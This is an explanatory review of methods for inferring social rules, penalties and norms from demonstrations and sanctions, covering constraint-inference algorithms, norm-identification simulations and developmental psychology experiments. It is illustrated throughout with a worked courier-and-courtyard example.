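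P(τ | C, wₖ) = exp(wₖ · φ(τ)) / Z(C, wₖ)

where φ(τ) counts the features along the route and Z, as before, adds up the exponentials for all permitted routes.

The program starts with a guess at each taste and works out how likely it is that each route came from each group. If a route has probability 0.08 under the first taste and 0.02 under the second, and the groups are equally common, the route counts 80 per cent towards the first group and 20 per cent towards the second. The program then adjusts each group's weights to fit the routes assigned to it. After that, it adds bans one at a time, using the same greedy search as Scobee and Sastry, but scores each ban by how much it improves the fit across everyone's routes. It repeats all these steps until the fit stops improving.

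The researchers tested MOCI on 20 simulated routes, ten from a walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Both had to go around water. On a grid of 25 tiles, MOCI's average squared error in the inferred bans was 0.027. A later version of Scobee and Sastry's algorithm scored 0.25, and Anwar and colleagues' neural network scored 0.36. If each tile is counted as either forbidden or permitted, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong tile per grid, and 0.25 means about six.

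The program also banned some ordinary tiles that neither walker had any reason to visit, including one in the top right corner of the example grid. According to the paper, the result depends heavily on the threshold for adding a ban. The program misses real obstacles if the threshold is too high, and bans tiles that the walkers merely disliked if it is too low. The designer picks this threshold, so the program's distinction between prohibition and preference depends on that choice.

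Separating the tastes also seems to contribute little to the low error. An appendix reports 50 runs in which MOCI fitted either one taste for everybody or two tastes.

| Measure | One taste | Two tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real bans it found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of inferred bans that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| F1, which combines the two shares | 0.891 | 0.907 |
| Average squared error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |

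F1 varied far more between runs than between the columns, with a standard deviation of 0.129 for two tastes and 0.155 for one. The version with one taste had almost exactly the error that the paper reports for MOCI in its comparison with older methods. Two tastes explained the routes only slightly better, making a set of 20 routes about twice as likely. MOCI's advantage may come from fitting a reward to the routes rather than from using two tastes, since the older methods take the reward as given.

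The experiment also does not show that MOCI can recognise a social rule. The water was impassable, so no walker had to decide whether to obey. Both walkers also disliked water, and the program correctly learned this as part of each one's taste. Either the impassability or the dislike would therefore have been enough to explain why they stayed out of the water.

MOCI would have more evidence for telling bans from tastes if a ban covered only part of a terrain. In MOCI, tastes apply to all grass or all rock, while bans apply to single tiles. A courier who wheels a trolley over the cobbles in the market square but never over those in the courtyard can't be avoiding cobbles in general. That contrast could suggest a rule even with only one courier, though the courier may dislike something else about the courtyard.

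The amount of data from people with each taste can matter too. Lin and Brown trained a single reward model on simulated users' choices between pairs of behaviours. In one test, the users who wanted a robot to move slowly supplied ten times as much data as the rest. The model correctly rated safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also gave extra reward for moving slowly, as though everyone wanted that. To avoid this, Lin and Brown learn several styles of behaviour and let a second program choose among them according to the new task. All the styles avoid what the users agreed was unsafe, but they would also have avoided anything harmless that all the users disliked.

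### How strict is the rule?

MOCI can infer only absolute bans, but people treat many rules as less than absolute. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) opens with a driver deciding whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. A robot meant to act as people do would need a measure of how serious each violation is.

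Their method takes the reward for the task as known and learns a penalty to subtract from it. It also turns each penalty into what the researchers call the probability that a move is forbidden:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ))

where σ measures how much the rewards vary. A move with no penalty scores 27 per cent, a penalty of σ scores 50 per cent, and a penalty of 5σ scores 98 per cent. Only the size of the penalty matters, so an intense dislike that is missing from the known reward scores as high as a real ban. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, say that such constraints typically come from morals, norms or rules, but the formula has no way of checking where a penalty came from.

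The researchers tested the method on small grids where one move in ten went in a random direction. With up to 100 demonstrations, it located the penalised places and moves well and seldom added false ones. Every true penalty in these tests was 50 points, compared with 4 for an ordinary step and 10 for reaching the goal. The tests therefore show that the method can find severe penalties, but not whether it can tell a mild one from a severe one. The demonstrators were also simulated. The 2021 paper leaves experiments with human decision makers for later, so it is still unclear whether the trade-offs are human-like.

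Strictness can also mean how often people may do something. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) describes how to learn limits that only have to hold on average, such as a cap of 3 units of energy per trip.

Their program also alternates between training an agent and adjusting the constraint, but it requires only that the demonstrators' average cost stay within the limit. On four small simulated tasks, its average squared error in the constraint was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method. The size of the learned cost means little by itself, because doubling both the cost and the limit leaves the rule unchanged.

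Gaurav and colleagues also applied the program to recordings of real traffic on German motorways, to learn which combinations of speed and distance from the car in front were unacceptable. The constraint it learned ruled out fewer of the combinations drivers had actually used than the rival methods did. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't show whether drivers leave a gap because the law requires it, because they fear a crash, or out of habit. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty and say it is why they assume a known reward.

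Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, come closest to measuring severity directly. They point out that a self-driving car should avoid both pedestrians and tree branches, but not with the same priority. For each feature of the environment, their program estimates whether it is a constraint and a weight for how bad a violation is. It repeatedly alters one of these estimates at random and tends to keep changes that fit the evidence better, which gives a range of plausible answers instead of a single one.

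In one test, the penalty was 10 points for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. The learner saw demonstrated routes sorted into good, bad and very bad groups, along with information about how far apart the groups should be. The usual model of preferences records only which of two routes is better, so it would struggle to learn that red is much worse than orange. The extra information tells the learner how much worse, but it comes from someone's judgement of the routes and can't be inferred from the routes alone.

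The robot can learn from the yes-or-no answer that a feature matters, but not whether anyone forbade it. The program multiplies the answer by the weight, so "yes" with a weight of −100 has exactly the same effect as a personal dislike of 100 points.

### Does a high enough penalty become a ban?

Within a fixed range of stakes, a large penalty can produce the same choices as a ban. Lin and Brown prove that every user will prefer every safe route to every unsafe one if the shared penalty K satisfies

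K > 2L · max |r_user|

where L is the number of steps in a route and max |r_user| is the largest personal reward or cost of a single step. The worst case is a safe route that is as unpleasant as possible and an unsafe one that is as pleasant as possible. For a route of ten steps, each worth between −1 and 1, the first totals −10 and the second totals 10 before the penalty. Any penalty above 20 therefore puts the safe route ahead.

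If a medicine is worth 40 points and can arrive in time only by crossing the courtyard, its value would still outweigh a penalty of 21. Raising the penalty to match the highest possible stakes means deciding in advance that nothing will ever justify crossing.

Hard constraints and penalties also treat accidents differently, even when the stakes stay the same. Suppose the pavement beside the courtyard is icy, and a robot walking on it has a one in a hundred chance of sliding over the boundary. A hard constraint that must hold with certainty rules out the pavement as well. A penalty of 50 lowers the pavement's expected value by only half a point, so the robot may still use it. Gaurav and colleagues prefer limits on the average partly because a robot in an unpredictable setting can rarely reduce the chance of a violation to zero.

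An absolute ban and a penalty also differ when every option breaks the rule. If a fire blocks the street and the courtyard is the only way out, a robot banned from crossing the courtyard has no permitted action, while a robot that is only penalized for crossing takes the shortest way across.

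## What do violations and sanctions reveal that compliance does not?

A violation can reveal a rule that compliance leaves in doubt, because other people may react to it. If couriers always walk around a cobbled courtyard, they might be obeying a rule, avoiding the cobbles or following a habit. If someone then crosses it and the porter shouts, the shout suggests that crossing is forbidden, since a dislike of cobbles wouldn't explain it. But the shout doesn't show why any particular courier avoids the courtyard. A courier who has gone around out of habit for ten years would take the same route whether or not there was a rule.

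Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards a possible ban as soon as one demonstration breaks it. A learner that also records people's reactions can treat the same violation as evidence for the ban, provided it has a reasonable estimate of how often people enforce rules and how often they shout for other reasons.

### One punished crossing

Suppose a learner starts with even odds that a courier's detours come from a ban on crossing the cobbles or from a strong dislike of them. It assumes that a courier crosses on one trip in 200 under a ban, and on one trip in 100 with the dislike. Someone shouts at half the people who cross if there is a ban, and at one in 100 if there isn't. Nobody shouts at a courier who goes round.

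| What the learner sees | Chance under a ban | Chance under a dislike | Probability of a ban afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet detour | 99.5% | 99% | 50.1% |
| A crossing and a shout | 0.25% | 0.01% | 96% |
| A crossing and no shout | 0.25% | 0.99% | 20% |

Observing a hundred uneventful detours raises the probability of a ban to only 62 per cent. It would take about 640 to raise it as much as the single punished crossing does.

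The crossing itself is evidence against a ban by two to one, because couriers cross half as often under a ban, but the shout is evidence for a ban by 50 to one. If people here were irritable enough to shout at one crosser in four even without a ban, the shout would favour a ban by only two to one. That would cancel out the crossing, and the learner would gain no evidence either way.

### Working back from a shout

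*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2013) describes Prohibition Norm Identification, an algorithm that starts from sanctions. In a simulated park, software agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter, and a few yell or shake their heads at litterers. The researchers assume that a newcomer can recognise these reactions as sanctions, but the newcomer doesn't know what provoked them.

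Whenever the newcomer sees a sanction, it looks up the offender's last few actions, usually three. It then counts how often each action, or sequence of actions, appears in these episodes. The paper works through ten such episodes.

| Events before the sanction | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Eating | 100% |
| Littering | 100% |
| Moving | 40% |
| Eating, then littering | 100% |
| Littering, then eating | 50% |
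| Eating twice in a row | 10% |
| Littering twice in a row | 0% |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, the newcomer removes moving from the list of candidate prohibitions but leaves eating, littering and the two mixed sequences on it. The algorithm counts repeated events because a park might tolerate one dropped wrapper but not two.

The algorithm finds eating and littering equally likely to be prohibited, since the offenders ate before they littered. To separate the two, the newcomer asks a nearby agent whether eating is prohibited, learns that it isn't, and then asks about littering. The newcomer has to ask because the algorithm examines only what happened before a sanction. It ignores the agents who ate, used a bin and drew no reaction, although comparing them with the litterers could have shown that eating wasn't the violation.

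In a test with 100 agents, four of whom punished littering, it took 91 rounds for every agent to identify the rule when agents could ask only the punishers. It took seven rounds when they could ask anyone who already knew the rule. But with the faster method, most agents who confirm the rule learned it directly or indirectly from the same four punishers, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

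The algorithm also drops rules when punishment stops. In another test, the last punisher left one part of the park at about round 463, and by round 560 the algorithm had dropped the rules against eating and littering there. That makes sense if nobody else cared about the rules, but sanctions also stop when everyone accepts and follows a rule, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two situations. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may drop a rule for this reason, get punished and have to learn it again. The method also misses sanctions that arrive late, such as a speeding ticket two days after the offence, and those that nobody can see, such as a loss of reputation.

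### Using obedience as well

Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi proposed a method in 2013 that needs no sanctions. As Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues describe it in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), the learner works out which plans people could be following, then looks for states they always avoid or always reach. If a courier could take any of three routes to the office but always avoids the courtyard, entering the courtyard becomes a candidate prohibition. If every trip passes through a checkpoint, passing through it becomes a candidate obligation. In its simplest form the method assumes that everybody obeys, so it would miss the prohibition if the courier crossed the courtyard even once. Oren and Meneguzzi suggested a version that tolerates some violations, but it needs too much memory for a problem of any reasonable size.

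Cranefield and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. For each possible rule, their program keeps the odds that the rule exists rather than no rule at all, and updates them after every observed path:

new odds = old odds × P(path | rule) / P(path | no rule) × P(reactions | path, rule) / P(reactions | path, no rule)

In their main tests, people comply 99 per cent of the time. Observers notice 99 per cent of violations and punish 99 per cent of those they notice. There is also a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone punishes a person for an unrelated reason. The chance of a sanction after a forbidden step is therefore

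0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

Without the rule it is 0.01, so a sanction favours the rule by 98 to one.

With these settings, seeing a courier cross the courtyard and get shouted at barely changes the odds of a ban. The tests treat all routes as equally attractive, so with only two routes a courier under no rule would cross half the time, and a courier under a ban would cross on one trip in 200. The crossing therefore counts 100 to one against a ban, and the shout counts 98 to one in favour. Each detour without a shout, by contrast, nearly doubles the odds. A punished crossing is strong evidence for a ban only if the learner expects more disobedience. If it assumes that people disregard rules on 30 per cent of trips, a punished crossing favours a ban by 29 to one.

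The model treats detours as strong evidence of a ban, even without a sanction, because it leaves out the courier's tastes. It can therefore mistake a dislike of cobbles for a ban, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can. The formula allows some routes to be more attractive than others, but Cranefield and colleagues weighted them equally and left unequal weights for later work.

They compared the three methods on a random network of 35 places. The first figure in each cell is the share of the learner's own journeys that obeyed the real rules. The second is the share of permitted journeys that the learner would make. Both are averages after 20 observations.

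| Chance of a violation | Bayesian method | Events before sanctions | States that plans avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The older methods inferred so many rules that they permitted almost no journeys. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the researchers wrote the real rules in its notation. Even so, the Bayesian learner broke a real rule on roughly four journeys in ten. It adopted about 18 of its most likely rules, which could include some with a lower probability than no rule at all.

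In a longer test with 30 per cent violations, observing sanctions made the learner's journeys more lawful but also led it to reject more permitted journeys. The researchers suspect that the learner mistook some unrelated punishments for enforcement.

### Rules written as formulas

A shout in the courtyard doesn't show exactly which rule the courier broke. "Never cross" and "never cross before the gate opens" could both explain it. To compare such candidates, a learner needs a language in which to write them, and Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use linear temporal logic. It adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The two courtyard rules become

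G ¬courtyard

(¬courtyard) U gateOpen

Their program searches for short formulas that the demonstrator obeys much better than someone acting at random would. It measures disobedience by a violation cost, the smallest number of time steps N that it would have to delete from the record for the rest to satisfy the formula φ:

Viol(φ) = min over N of Σ γᵗ, summed over the deleted steps t

As before, γ gives later steps less weight. One brief crossing adds only a little to the penalty the program assigns to the rule "never cross", so the program can keep the rule despite the lapse.

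A violation may also be bad luck. In the first test, a demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state but succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. When the program scored rules by what happened, in 18 of 20 runs it favoured a rule that nobody could satisfy. When it scored them by what the demonstrator chose to do, it found the right rule, "always be in the good state", in all 20.

The second test used a cleaning robot whose rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The program never recovered this rule, and instead returned simpler ones that lead to the same behaviour, such as "the room is always clean". The search took about nine hours on average in a world with only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested letting the learner ask the demonstrator about new situations. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that similarly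 learns temporal rules by asking questions that distinguish between the candidates.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares explicit rules with inverse reinforcement learning. In its example, a robot should care for a patient only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. The patient signals only occasionally, and the robot's description of the current situation doesn't include earlier signals, so a reward function based on that description can't represent the rule. In 500 trials, a robot that learned rewards from correct demonstrations did the wrong thing on 30 to 70 per cent of time steps.

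A designer could fix this by adding the last signal to the description. The researchers reply that a designer who knows which part of the past matters already knows most of the rule. But their own method didn't find the consent rule. They wrote it by hand to produce the demonstrations, and they say the search would take a long time to recover it.

Kasenberg and colleagues also tested demonstrators who followed no rules and just collected random rewards on a small grid. The program still produced formulas, and a robot that obeyed them often collected almost as much reward as the demonstrator. They count this as a strength, because the method can predict behaviour even when nobody is following a rule. But for a learner trying to tell a rule from a preference, these formulas are false positives, since a courier who merely prefers the street would also yield the formula "never cross".

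In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) train a learner in a simulated supermarket, assuming that every shopper it observes obeys the rules. If all shoppers take the same action in a given spot, the learner marks that action as obligatory. If they differ, it marks their choices as permitted. In either case, it marks all other actions as forbidden. After 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets, it had marked a single action as obligatory in 278 of the 349 squares where it had something to learn.

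The learner completed the task almost every time from the start of training, and the researchers report that it broke no rules. They concede that an "obligatory" action may only be the best one, and a "forbidden" one may only be inefficient. For example, the learner inferred from two complete shopping trips that shoppers must take a basket and must pay. The supermarket had a rule against leaving without paying, but none of its listed rules required a basket. The demonstrator took one because it was part of the task.

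### "That's mine!"

A reprimand in words can carry more information than a shout. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a robot that learns from both reprimands and permissions. If the robot starts to throw away a red block and a user says, "No Baxter, that's mine!", the robot records that the block belongs to the user and that it must not throw away this block or, in general, anything else the user owns.

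When someone forbids an action on an object, the program looks for a general rule that covers that case but few of the objects it is allowed to act on. When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the program narrows the rule. Permissions give direct evidence of where a prohibition stops, which the courier's record lacks.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners. The rules forbade throwing away owned blocks, picking up one person's blocks and collecting red blocks. The program received labels showing whether each action was allowed for all, half or a quarter of the blocks, and had to predict any remaining labels from the rules it learned.

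| Share of permissions given | Accuracy, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Assuming that everything was allowed would have scored 58.3 per cent. When the program had to clear away all 20 blocks and someone corrected each mistake, it made about six mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that never learned. The program treated any move that wasn't corrected as approved, which works only if the supervisor notices and corrects every mistake.

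Even a spoken reprimand can be ambiguous. If someone stops the robot from throwing away a block that it believes nobody owns, either the block has an owner or another rule forbids throwing it away. Tan and colleagues use a heuristic to choose between these explanations. If the current rules contradict more than 10 per cent of the instructions so far, the program looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps them and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

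An owner's wish can be enough to create a prohibition, so the line between preference and prohibition is unusual here. In the researchers' demonstration, the robot refused to throw away one user's block when a second user asked. The second user then claimed to be the block's only owner, and the robot threw it away because it had learned the rule but could not check the claim.

### Rules that nobody enforces

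A learner can look for shared rules without any sanctions if it assumes that everyone follows the same ones. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) tested this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, using a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents earned reward by eating apples, but apples grew back more slowly if the agents picked too many or let the river get dirty. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as not taking apples from other agents' land, while a newcomer watched.

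The newcomer considered 68 possible rules. For each one, it calculated how agents would act if they followed the rule while pursuing their own interests, and raised the rule's probability when the agents' actions matched this prediction. Because it assumed that the agents shared the same rules, it could pool its observations of all three.

More observation helped the newcomer find real rules but also led it to accept more false ones. After 75 steps, it had found 25 per cent of the real rules, and 47 per cent of the rules it accepted were real. After 300 steps, it had found 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one rule, only 6 per cent of the rules the newcomer accepted after 300 steps were real.

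Some of the false rules were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The newcomer concluded, for example, that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty. The river never got that dirty, because the agents cleaned it regularly. Adding sanctions would not have corrected this error, since nobody had a chance to break the supposed rule. The newcomer would have needed to see the others move while the river was that dirty.

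The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a duty that was hard to fulfil. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this rule a probability of only 0.4. A reprimand for a farmer who hadn't paid would have helped by showing that the duty still applied.

When a violation goes unpunished, the learner has to judge how strongly that counts against a ban. Under Cranefield and colleagues' settings, observers punish about 98 per cent of violations. One unpunished violation therefore cuts the odds of a ban by a factor of 50, even before the learner considers how unlikely the violation was. In one of the park simulations, the punishers reacted to only 5 per cent of forbidden eating. At that rate, an unpunished violation should lower the odds by only about 5 per cent. A learner that expects strict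 enforcement will wrongly dismiss a rule that people seldom enforce.

Rules can also persist without punishment. Oldenburg and Tan replaced their agents one by one with newcomers, and some prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, while obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. In another test, three agents that began with no established rules came to share some just by watching and copying one another, and many of these rules served no purpose.

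### What people expect of one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri classifies shared patterns of behaviour by people's reasons for following them, and a sanction may not reveal those reasons. In her terms, people follow a custom, such as putting up an umbrella in the rain, because it suits each of them whatever the others do. They follow a descriptive norm because they expect others to follow it, as when people in a crowded corridor keep to the side that everyone else uses. They follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and also believe that others think they should. Sanctions often back up that second belief, but Bicchieri's definition doesn't require them.

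Prohibition, preference or habit could keep a town's couriers out of a courtyard, and in each case the reactions to a newcomer who crosses it could be misleading.

| Pattern | Why couriers go round | What might happen to a newcomer who crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | Each of them dislikes the cobbles | A resident shouts because the trolley woke the baby |
| Descriptive norm | Each expects to meet the others at the corner and swap parcels | A colleague left waiting at the corner complains |
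| Social norm | Each believes that the others go round and think every courier should | Nothing, because nobody wants to make a scene |

A learner that relies on sanctions would infer a prohibition in the first two cases and miss the third. To catch the third, it would need to find out what the couriers believe about one another. If they would start crossing once they learned that the others no longer cared, the shared expectation was what kept them from crossing. Couriers who simply dislike the cobbles would keep avoiding them.

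Savarimuthu and colleagues define norms more narrowly, as rules whose violation brings a sanction. They also let punishers act on personal standards that nobody else shares, which is how the rule against littering starts in their park. Four agents in 100 object to litter, the others notice them yelling, and soon every agent reports a rule. The first newcomers to infer a group norm are wrong about what the group thinks, but the norm can become real if enough agents come to expect the same of one another.

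Repeated sanctions from one person are weaker evidence of a prohibition than their number suggests. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that some resident hates noisy trolleys and shouts at everyone who crosses. If all the shouts come from the same window, they can raise the odds of a ban at most tenfold, however many there are. Cranefield and colleagues' formula would count each shout as fresh evidence, because it treats punishments unrelated to any norm as independent accidents. They suggest considering who is punishing, so that the learner discounts someone who keeps objecting to people with a good record of following rules.

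## How do children and adults tell rules from tastes and habits?

People use much of the same evidence as the algorithms, such as which options someone passed up and how many others behave the same way. They also use cues that few algorithms receive, such as a hesitation or the word "always". Adults tend to assume that others are following a plan even when habit is just as likely, and young children see rules in behaviour that nobody has prescribed. None of the experiments below asked people to choose among a rule, a taste and a habit to explain an avoided action, so the evidence comes from comparing two explanations at a time.

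### Expecting a habit

In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether people expect others to act out of habit. In their first experiment, 264 adults looked at a map and predicted which way someone would travel between work and home. The traveller had taken the shortest path either twice or eight times before a new short cut opened. After two trips, 94 per cent of participants expected the traveller to use the short cut, and after eight trips, 86 per cent still did. Repetition shifted their ratings by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

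Real travellers are probably less flexible. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the short cuts that opened later. When the researchers told participants that the traveller had ignored the short cut, 43 per cent of those who had seen two trips explained this with words that suggest habit, compared with 57 per cent of those who had seen eight. But these words included "always" and "familiar", which could also describe someone who simply liked the old route.

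The next two experiments suggest that people need a prompt to think of habit. The researchers asked 51 adults how likely a commuter called Bob was to take a new short cut after between 5 and 100 days on his usual route, and mentioned that he might have formed a habit. The adults put the chance that he would stick to the old route at about 30 per cent after five days, rising to about 50 per cent with more days. When the researchers asked 33 other adults the same question without mentioning habit, the number of days made no significant difference to their predictions. The average correlation between days and predictions was 0.06, compared with 0.57 when habit was mentioned.

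People thought of habit more readily in a story about a door. A new employee learns that his office doorknob works if he turns it clockwise but sticks if he turns it the other way. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The first row of the table comes from one experiment, and the other two rows come from another.

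| What participants knew about the moment | His knobs at home turn clockwise | His knobs at home turn anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 83 | 41 |
| He is late and turns the knob at once | 85 | 33 |
| He is early and hesitates first | 84 | 64 |

In a further experiment, participants were also less confident that he would turn the knob the right way if he was thinking hard about a meeting (an average of 54) than if he was focused (67). Psychologists expect habits to take over under time pressure and distraction, so people's intuitions match the theory here.

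Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may expect more planning in navigation than in turning a doorknob. Participants also learn from the story, but not from the map, that the employee wants to get into his office, has heard the warning, and now defeats his purpose by making his old movement. This setup resembles the devaluation test for habits.

Participants also blamed the employee less when they could attribute his mistake to habit. In one version, he turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day. Average blame was 69 out of 100 if his knobs at home turned clockwise, and 48 if they turned anticlockwise. In three later experiments, the difference was only 7 to 10 points. If bystanders react the same way, a mild reprimand might mean that the rule is minor or that the offender has an excuse. A learner should therefore be careful about judging a rule's importance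 from the strength of a reaction.

### What else the person could have chosen

When people infer someone's preferences, they consider what that person turned down. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017), Jern, Lucas and Kemp gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices. Some students saw choices between bags of sweets, where the chosen bag always included a sweet called X. They ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. The other students saw choices between sets of electric shocks and ranked them by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

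Jern and colleagues predicted the rankings with the same kind of formula as the maximum entropy model and used Bayes's rule to infer the person's tastes from the choice. In one of their examples, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 points, and the observer's initial estimate for sweet X is 1.40. The estimate rises to 1.51 if the person takes X over one other sweet, and to 1.56 if the person takes it over two. If X is in every bag, the estimate stays at 1.40, because the person would have got X anyway.

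The model's rankings for sweets had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average rankings. A simpler model, based only on how likely the choice would be if X were the person's favourite, had a correlation of −0.51 because it left out how likely the choice was whatever the person's tastes. An observer makes the same mistake by concluding that a courier is obeying a ban because a ban would explain the detour, without asking how likely the detour was anyway.

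The students rated a choice of X alone over a bag of four other sweets as the strongest evidence, where the person gave up quantity to get X. They ranked cards with only one bag lowest, even below cards where X was in every bag, although neither kind gives any evidence about X. For shocks, the model's best correlation was 0.93, and individual students agreed less with one another. A courier's detour is also about avoiding something unpleasant, so this is a reason for some caution in applying the sweets result to it.

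A locked gate, an owner or a rule can stop someone from choosing an option. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016), children saw someone take a worse toy instead of a better one. Three- and four-year-olds were more likely to think the person preferred the worse toy if the person had taken it than if the person had taken neither. From age five, children also considered whether something had physically prevented the person from taking the better toy.

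The last of these experiments compared different kinds of obstacle. Five- and six-year-olds allowed for physical obstacles and for social or moral ones, but had difficulty when the person lacked knowledge. Adults allowed for physical obstacles and ignorance, but when a toy belonged to someone else, they judged the person's choice as though it had been free. This result is the closest to the courier's case, because ownership makes an action wrong without making it impossible. Perhaps the adults assumed that someone who really wanted the better toy would have asked for it.

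Constraints that never change are also easy to overlook. *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices* describes an experiment with 133 children aged 5 to 12, some of whom saw people choosing freely before seeing people with restricted options. In the journal version, Amemiya and colleagues report that seeing the freer choices first made children more sensitive to the restrictions. If every courier in town has always faced the same no-entry sign, an observer may stop treating the sign as a reason for the couriers' detours.

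Expectations about a group can have a similar effect. *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* reports that most of 246 children aged 5 to 10 ignored the lack of alternatives when the choice fitted a stereotype. If the only toy available to a girl was a doll, they still tended to conclude that she liked dolls.

### Finding rules that nobody made

Young children also make the opposite mistake and take ordinary behaviour for a rule. Marco Schmidt and his colleagues found that three-year-olds could infer a norm from a single action. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules* reports that the children saw rules where adults saw none and insisted that others follow them. Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, say that children of this age infer rules "promiscuously" from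 evidence as slight as someone acting on purpose.

An earlier paper, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, reports that children can see a new action as governed by a rule even when the demonstrator doesn't talk about rules or behave like a teacher. But three-year-olds don't treat every pattern as binding. In *Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues (2016) let 96 three-year-olds agree on made-up rules with puppets. The children enforced a rule only on puppets that had agreed to it, and thought that a rule needed everyone's agreement.

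Children turn descriptions of what a group does into rules for its members. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told participants about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who ate different food and played different games, then asked about individuals who behaved like the other group. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad for a Hibble to behave like a Glerk, though less so as they got older. They disapproved less when the researchers introduced the characters as individuals rather than as members of a group.

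This could lead a child to mistake a custom for a norm. "Couriers go round the courtyard" would suggest that couriers ought to go round, while "this courier goes round" would suggest it less strongly. Tworek and Cimpian offer an explanation for such inferences, based on five studies with 629 children and adults. People tend to explain a pattern by the inherent qualities of the things involved. For example, they might assume that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, which can easily lead them to think that giving roses is the right thing to do.

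Adults in Roberts's study didn't share the children's disapproval, but adults can also treat common behaviour as more acceptable. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey in 30 European countries in which adults who thought questionable behaviour such as avoiding tax was more common also tended to find it easier to justify. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people who approve of something may also notice it more or know more people who do it.

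Wording can help children separate a norm from a taste. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) invited 104 children aged about three and a half to set up a tea party. Each child picked a favourite item, such as a doughnut, then heard someone on a video call recommend a less attractive one, such as vegetables. The speaker said either "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack" or "For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack".

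The children followed the speaker instead of their own choice about 28 per cent of the time after the first wording and 18 per cent after the second. They usually kept their own choice even when they heard about a norm, and they seldom objected when a puppet ignored the speaker. The two sentences differ in several ways, including "we" versus "I" and "always" versus "today", so the experiment doesn't show which words mattered. People also use "we always" to describe a mere custom.

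A courier who is obeying a sign should behave differently once the sign is taken down, but four-year-olds don't seem to think of rules this way. In *No Fair!*, children of this age judged whether breaking a rule would become acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Seventy per cent said breaking a moral rule would still be wrong, and 64 per cent said the same about conventions, a difference that was not significant.

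### Learning a rule from a few examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *Rational rules*, argues that people work out what rules cover by using the same statistical reasoning that they use for other subjects. The central idea is the size principle. When a narrow rule and a broad rule both fit the known violations, each new violation favours the narrow one, because the broad rule would have allowed many other violations to turn up. If h is a possible rule, size(h) is the share of possible violations that it covers, and D is a set of n examples, then

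P(D | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

Suppose one in five people who cross a courtyard is pushing a trolley, and a porter stops four people, all with trolleys. If the rule barred everyone from crossing and the porter stopped people at random, the chance that all four would have trolleys would be 0.2⁴, or one in 625. If the rule bars only trolleys, all four are certain to have them. An observer can therefore infer that crossing without a trolley is probably allowed, even though nobody has said so.

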